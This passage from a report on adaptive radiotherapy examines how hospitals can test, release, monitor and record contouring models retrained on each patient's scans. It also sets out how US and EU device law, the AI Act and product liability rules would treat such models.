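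Testing 20 courses should reveal a common fault, such as a scanner setting that spoils most contours. A failure that affects one patient in 20 has a 64% chance of appearing in those courses, and one that affects one in 100 has only an 18% chance. The Royal College of Radiologists acknowledges that rare failures are hard to find this way, and still relies mainly on clinicians looking at each contour. Adding difficult cases makes failures more likely to appear, but the failure rate then no longer describes ordinary patients, so it makes sense to report the two groups separately.

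Physicists can also plant faults in the test courses to see whether the checks detect them. They might load another patient's weights, shift a set of contours by a few slices or interrupt the training halfway. The IAEA recommends repeating tests of this kind regularly, using data designed to set off an alarm, because an automatic check can stop working without anyone noticing. It also says that ideally staff should be unable to use the AI system while its checks are inactive.

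The test courses can also help set acceptance limits for each retrained model. One limit might reject a model if its contours on the patient's older scans are more than 2 mm worse than the previous model's. Physicists can apply several possible limits to the stored courses and count how many bad contours each would have prevented at the next session and how many good models it would have rejected. A strict limit that wrongly rejects 5% of good models would do so at least once for about 72% of patients over 25 updates. That is tolerable if the software keeps the previous day's model, but not if a physicist has to investigate each rejection before the patient arrives.

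The previous model's score on the latest scan is more informative than the new model's, since the previous model contoured that scan before anyone had approved contours for it. As the course goes on, these scores show whether the procedure suits this patient. If they are worse than the population model's for two or three fractions in a row, the hospital could switch that patient to the population model. No such scores exist before the first fraction, so the hospital has to rely on results from other patients.

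### Silent running and staged release

The next stage is silent running, in which the procedure runs alongside live treatment but nobody sees or uses its contours. Staff can check things that a replay on tidy stored data can miss, such as whether the update finishes before the next session, whether the software picks up the contours they actually approved, and what it does after a session is stopped and restarted. Because silent running doesn't change anyone's treatment, several hospitals can also use it to safely collect data from the 300 patients needed to look for rare failures.

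During silent running, the approved contours stay independent of the new model. But if clinicians made them by correcting registered contours, a comparison against them would still be biased towards registration. Silent running also can't show how well clinicians correct the model's errors, or whether uncorrected errors build up as the model trains on its own edited contours. Testing either requires clinicians to see and use the model's output.

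A cautious hospital would therefore release the procedure in steps. It could begin with models tuned once on the planning scan, applied only to organs some distance from the target and used by a few clinicians who have practised spotting planted errors. Daily retraining would come next, and target contours last. Once clinicians start from the model's contours, a second observer would have to outline the scans from a sample of sessions from scratch to detect gradual drift.

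*Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* lists reporting standards for these stages. DECIDE-AI covers small early studies in live care, including safety and how people use the system. SPIRIT-AI covers the protocols of later trials, and CONSORT-AI covers their results, including an analysis of errors. The review recommends recording how clinicians check and override a model's recommendations from the start, even before its accuracy is established.

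Prospective testing of patient-specific contouring models seems to be at an early stage. Wang and colleagues write that they are validating their method prospectively with two other institutions. A limited literature search found no completed prospective study of these models, although one may exist.

### Monitoring, upgrades and stop rules

After release, a hospital can track how much clinicians change the model's contours. A platform described in the ESTRO (2026) congress abstracts does this continuously. Physicists have to choose how many recent patients to average over. The IAEA explains that averaging over a short period produces false alarms because the numbers vary by chance, while averaging over a long one may delay the discovery of a fault. With daily retraining, it would also help to plot the corrections by fraction number, because an average over all sessions could hide a model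 that starts well and gets worse towards the end of each course.

Fewer corrections can also be a sign of complacency, so the hospital needs other measures. *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions*, a review of AI in gynaecological cancer, recommends monitoring dose, side effects and treatment delays as well as contour corrections. Its example is a contouring model that saves time but causes hidden misses of the target. But side effects and recurrences take months or years to appear, too late to protect the first patients.

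Software upgrades call for a regression test, in which staff rerun old cases and compare the results with those from the previous version. *Clinical evaluation and regression test of a commercial deep‐learning auto‐segmentation model* (Barati, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test of ordinary population models at a Texas hospital, using 75 stored cases from four parts of the body. Most average scores changed little, and some improved, but in one of the 18 chest patients the new version drew the spinal canal along the chest wall. One failure in 18 is compatible with a true failure rate from 0.1% to 27%. The researchers describe grossly wrong contours like this one in the text but left them out of their plots comparing the two versions. They also note that the field has no agreed standard for such tests.

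The regression test for a patient-specific procedure has to replay whole courses, because an upgrade may change both the starting network and the way it learns. Stored courses don't help when the scanner changes. The IAEA advises that a hospital may need to recommission its software when it buys a new imaging device, and here that would mean collecting complete courses on the new machine, perhaps during another period of silent running. Patients who are partway through treatment when the software is upgraded should, if possible, finish with the version they started on, because nobody will have tested a model trained partly by one version and partly by another.

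The IAEA recommends that physicists define, for each check, what result requires action and what the action is, from recording the problem to withdrawing the system. A patient-specific procedure needs such rules for a single contour, for one patient's model and for the whole procedure. For example, a hospital might suspend the whole procedure if two of the first 50 patients have a serious failure. This rule would stop the procedure 97% of the time if the true failure rate were 10%, 72% of the time if it were 5%, and 9% of the time even if it were only 1%. The hospital must also define a serious failure beforehand, because staff may otherwise be tempted to explain away the second one.

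If a clinic suspends the procedure while some patients are partway through treatment, staff would have to use the fallback methods for those patients' remaining scans. Clinicians who have relied on good first contours for months may have become slower at contouring by hand. The IAEA suggests rehearsing the fallback for critical systems.

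## How regulators treat a model that changes for each patient

A hospital can test and suspend an update procedure under its own rules, but a company needs a regulator's permission to sell one. Regulators usually examine a finished product, and nightly retraining changes the product after that examination. A limited search found no regulator's decision on a contouring model retrained for each patient, so companies and hospitals have to work out its legal position from general rules.

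### What regulators have authorised so far

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Adaptive radiotherapy systems belong to class II, the middle one, and reach the market through 510(k) clearance. To get it, the maker must show that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions. The maker rarely has to run a clinical trial. Most class III devices instead need premarket approval, which requires direct evidence that the device is safe and effective.

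Guberina and colleagues point out that in both Europe and the United States, authorised adaptive systems are meant to assist clinicians, not to work unsupervised. Qualified clinicians must review and approve the contours, and both a physician and a medical physicist must approve each new plan.

The networks in these systems appear to be fixed. Varian told the FDA that the weights did not change while the product was in use when it applied for clearance of version 2.0 of its Ethos planning software, which was granted in April 2024. Varian's summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *Ethos Treatment Management (3.0); Ethos Treatment Planning (2.0)*, describes 4,769 scans for training and 1,045 for testing. A model qualified only if experts judged that its contours needed minor changes or none in at least 80% of test cases. The application included no clinical tests, although Varian acknowledged that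 a software fault could directly cause serious injury or death. Expert review of test cases makes sense for a fixed network, because every hospital receives the same network that the experts assessed.

Documents for other products are similar. According to Innolitics' *AI-Rad Companion Organs RT*, the models in this Siemens contouring product are locked. The models in Oncospace, a planning aid that Innolitics also lists, are locked too. The maker of RayStation, planning software that the FDA (2025) cleared, trains its segmentation models offline. Varian's AI Contouring, which the FDA (2026) cleared in July 2026, consists of "version-controlled" modules, which suggests but does not prove that its networks are fixed.

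Varian's tests for AI Contouring also show how much the authorisation relies on human review. An organ could be included if it passed two of three tests: overlap, average surface distance and users' ratings. The right coronary artery failed the overlap test, with a Dice score of 0.27 against 0.38 for an earlier product, but could still qualify by passing the other two. Users must review, edit and accept every contour in separate software.

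No document for these five products describes retraining on a patient's own scans. MedTech Dive reported in December 2024 that AI devices on the US market were locked, though a product that retrains for each patient may have appeared since or may exist in another country. The European Patent Office's *Patient-Specific Auto-Segmentation in Online Adaptive Radiotherapy* (2024) is a patent application, first filed in the United States in November 2022, for software that fine-tunes a segmentation model on a clinician's corrected contour. The application shows commercial interest but is not evidence that the software has been used in patients.

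### The FDA's plan for future changes

A maker normally needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. If each night's retraining counted as such a change, the maker would need a new clearance before every session. In December 2022, Congress created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, in which the maker describes future changes in its original application. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, this applies only if the change is consistent with the plan and the device remains safe and effective.

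The current advice is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which is not legally binding. A plan has three parts:

- a description of the changes,
- a protocol for making and testing them, and
- an assessment of their benefits and risks.

Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance, the protocol has to explain how the maker will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate its performance and deliver updates. The FDA recommends that the maker propose only a small number of specific changes that it can verify.

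The FDA will consider plans for automatic changes, which software makes without human review, but warns that these are more complex. It suggests that makers limit what the software may change and recommends discussing such plans with the agency before applying. The FDA also distinguishes global changes, which are the same on every device, from local ones, which can differ between hospitals or individual patients. Makers must justify local changes. Ballard Spahr (2025), a law firm, confirms that in the August 2025 edition of its guidance, the FDA still asks makers whether changes are automatic or manual, global or local, and how often they will occur.

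The table applies the FDA's main questions to nightly retraining. The answers are illustrations, not taken from any application.

| What the FDA asks | A possible answer |
|---|---|
| What will change? | Only the weights; the network's design, the organs and the scanner type stay fixed |
| Who or what makes the change? | Software, within set limits on training time and data |
| Where does it apply? | To one patient; every hospital starts from the same population model |
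| How often? | After each fraction |
| What data does it use? | The patient's scans and the approved contours behind the delivered plans |
| How will the maker test it? | On whole past courses in advance, and with automatic checks on each new model |
| What happens if a check fails? | The software records the failure and keeps the previous model |
| What does the user see? | The model's version and the last scan it trained on, beside the contour |

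Some of the FDA's other questions are harder to answer, such as how the maker will identify and limit overfitting, because patient-specific training overfits on purpose. The maker would have to justify this overfitting and show that the software cannot load one patient's model for another.

The FDA also wants test data that was not used in training, generally from other hospitals. A maker can provide this for the update procedure, but not for each patient's model. The software could withhold the newest approved scan from training and use it as a test, but in a short course this would make the model less accurate. For rectal tumours, where extra scans brought a clear gain only from the fourth session onwards, it would probably delay that gain until the fifth and last session.

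A maker must also follow its own protocol closely. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a company retrains ventilator software as planned but uses a different reference standard from the one in its protocol, so it needs a new authorisation. In radiotherapy, the reference standard is the approved contour. If a hospital moved contour approval from oncologists to radiation therapists, as some clinics want to do, the models would learn from the therapists' contours. A protocol that specified oncologists' contours might no longer cover the resulting updates.

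The FDA expects the maker to record a failed model update and not to use it, but it also lists retraining failures and missed performance targets among possible deviations from the maker's change control plan. A serious deviation can make the device illegal to sell, so it would be sensible for the plan to include rejecting some models and returning to an earlier one as normal events.

The FDA's examples include ventilator software that changes from site to site, but no software that changes from patient to patient. The guidance therefore does not rule out such software, without showing what evidence would be enough. The FDA may give more advice. MedTech Dive reported that the head of the agency's device centre said in April 2026 that it planned to finish its guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life. The FDA had placed that guidance on the lower-priority of its two lists.

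### European device law and hospitals that make their own

In the European Union, contouring software comes under the Medical Device Regulation. Software that informs treatment decisions belongs at least to class IIa, and to a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. Before the maker can sell the software, a government-designated organisation called a notified body assesses the maker's quality system and technical documents. The maker must also tell the notified body about planned substantial changes. The Regulation has no procedure like the FDA's change control plan.

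A hospital that makes a device for its own use can avoid most of these requirements under Article 5(5). The device must still meet the relevant general requirements for safety and performance, and the hospital must

- make and use it under a suitable quality management system,
- not transfer it to another legal entity,
- justify why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs as well,
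- document the design, manufacture and performance, and publish a declaration, and
- review experience from clinical use and correct any problems.

The exemption does not cover production on an industrial scale.

This may be the easiest legal route for a university hospital that wants to use its own patient-specific models. As long as no company sells an equivalent product, the hospital can argue that its patients' needs are unmet. If a company started selling one, the hospital would have to show that the product performed less well for its patients. The hospital also couldn't simply give its software to a hospital run by a separate organisation, which makes it harder to collect data from the hundreds of patients needed to look for rare failures.

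A hospital takes more legal risk by fine-tuning a purchased network than by building its own. The notified body assessed the product with the maker's weights and for the maker's stated purpose. If the hospital changes the weights in a way that could affect compliance, it may take on the maker's legal duties.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of high-risk systems, which include AI in medical devices that need a notified body's assessment. Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, reports that such devices stay in the high-risk category under the amendments agreed in 2026. Providers must manage risks, control data quality, keep technical documentation, build in automatic logging and make human oversight possible. A device that a hospital makes for itself needs no notified body, so it probably falls outside the high-risk category.

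Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that keep learning after sale to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Daily retraining on approved contours creates this risk. A provider would need to show how it limits the effect, for example by keeping the planning contour in every training set.

Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification normally requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the law. Changes to a system that keeps learning do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. This works much like the FDA's plan. Nightly retraining could avoid a new assessment if the provider had described the procedure and its limits at the start.

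These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. Cooley, another law firm, reports that the amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. According to the European Parliament, the law delays the duties for AI in regulated products until 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* also describes a grace period for systems already on the market. Under the Act, the high-risk duties apply to those systems only if their design later changes significantly. It is unclear whether new weights for each patient would count as a change in design.

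The rules may change again before 2028. Taylor Wessing describes a European Commission proposal from December 2025 to make device law the main framework for AI in medical devices.

In 2023, the UK's device regulator, the MHRA, joined the FDA and Health Canada in publishing five guiding principles for change control plans. The principles favour limited changes that are supported by evidence and explained to users, but they are not law.

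### Is each retrained network a new device?

One view is that every retrained network is a modified device. New weights can produce a different contour on the same scan, and evidence about the old weights does not guarantee that the new ones are as good, since tuning sometimes makes contours worse. The FDA's wording also supports this view, because it lists changes for individual patients among the modifications that a plan can cover.

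Taken literally, however, this view is awkward to apply. In *Incorporating patient-specific information for the development of rectal tumor auto-segmentation models*, tuning on all earlier scans produced a separate model for each patient and fraction, or 39 models for ten test patients. With one model per fraction, a hospital treating 300 patients a year with 25 fractions each would make 7,500 models. The FDA notes that a new version of a device generally needs a new unique identifier, the code that regulators use to trace products. Thousands of identifiers, each for a model used once, would do little to help trace a fault.

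The other view is that the update procedure is the device and the weights are patient data, like a contour or a plan. Existing products give this view some support. Deformable registration calculates millions of displacements for each new scan, and an optimiser produces a new plan every day, but regulators do not treat each result as a new device. RayStation lets users build templates from scans they have already contoured and uses these to contour new patients, so its clearance already covers a function whose output depends on contours that a hospital supplies.

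Implants made to fit one patient are another precedent. The FDA can clear a range of shapes and sizes, called a design envelope, within which the maker produces each implant from the patient's scan. An update procedure could work the same way, with limits on the training data, the training time and the results of checks.

These comparisons have weaknesses. A technician can measure an implant against its envelope, but nobody can tell from a network's weights how it will contour the next scan. A displacement map applies to one pair of scans, and a clinician can immediately see its effect on the contour, whereas weights carry over to later sessions, along with any errors introduced by training. The comparison with registration therefore works best for test-time adaptation that discards its weights after each session.

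A change control plan looks like the safer choice for a company selling in the United States, because the FDA already says such a plan can include local changes for individual patients. Calling the weights patient data would not save the company much work, since regulators would still want evidence from many courses of treatment that the update procedure produces safe models. Under either approach, a change to the update procedure would be a change to the device itself.

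### Who answers for a bad update

Several parties could have prevented a harmful update. Suppose a model learns to leave out the lower end of a tumour, and the cancer later returns there. The maker designed the update procedure and its checks. The hospital decided to use the procedure, trained the staff and supplied the scans. A clinician approved the contour that left out part of the tumour.

Current authorisations rely heavily on the clinician's review, because the software only proposes contours. This is reasonable for obvious errors but less so for small errors in faint edges, which the physicians in Essen only partly corrected. A manufacturer who knows this cannot rely on review alone. Clinicians may also not realise that a contour they approve for treatment will be used to train the model for later sessions. Software could let them approve the two uses separately, so that a hurried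 contour that is good enough for treatment can be kept out of the training data.

Responsibility is clearer for some faults. If the software trains on an unapproved contour, the maker should have prevented it. If a hospital switches off a check or uses a scanner outside the product's specifications, the hospital bears more of the responsibility. A hospital that builds its own procedure takes on the maker's responsibilities as well as its own. Responsibility is hardest to assign when a model passes every check and still draws a plausible but wrong contour, because everyone may have followed the rules.

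A revised Product Liability Directive will change European law on compensation for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly includes software. Courts deciding whether a product was defective must consider its ability to keep learning after sale. They must also presume a defect if the maker fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to, so good records would protect makers as well as patients.

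### Records that link a model to a contour

Investigators looking into a missed target would need to know which model drew the contour and what data it was trained on. The table lists the minimum information they would probably need.

| Record | What investigators could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Versions of the starting network and the update procedure | Whether other patients have models with the same fault |
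| Each training scan and its exact contours | Whether the error was already in the training data |
| The saved weights, with a digital fingerprint | Whether the same model draws the same contour again |
| Results of every check, including rejected models | Whether a warning came before the error |
| The model loaded at each session | Whether the patient received the right version |
| The contour before and after editing | Whether the model made the error or a person did |
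| Who approved the contour and plan, and when | Who reviewed the error, and how long they had |

The hospital must keep the model's original contour. If it stores only the approved version, nobody can later tell the model's errors from the clinician's edits or measure whether the model was getting worse.

Saving the weights is safer than relying on retraining, which may not give exactly the same network. Storage is affordable. A network with 30 million weights, at four bytes each, takes up 120 megabytes, so 25 versions need 3 gigabytes per patient. For 500 patients a year, that is 1.5 terabytes, or several times as much if each organ has its own network. Hospitals should protect these files as carefully as scans, since a network overfitted to one person may reveal something about that person's anatomy.

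Legal minimum periods for keeping records may be too short. The AI Act will require logs to be kept for at least six months. The FDA cites a rule that manufacturers keep records for the expected life of the device, and for at least two years after its release. A recurrence or late side effect can appear five or more years after radiotherapy, so the weights and contours should be kept as long as the rest of the patient's treatment record.
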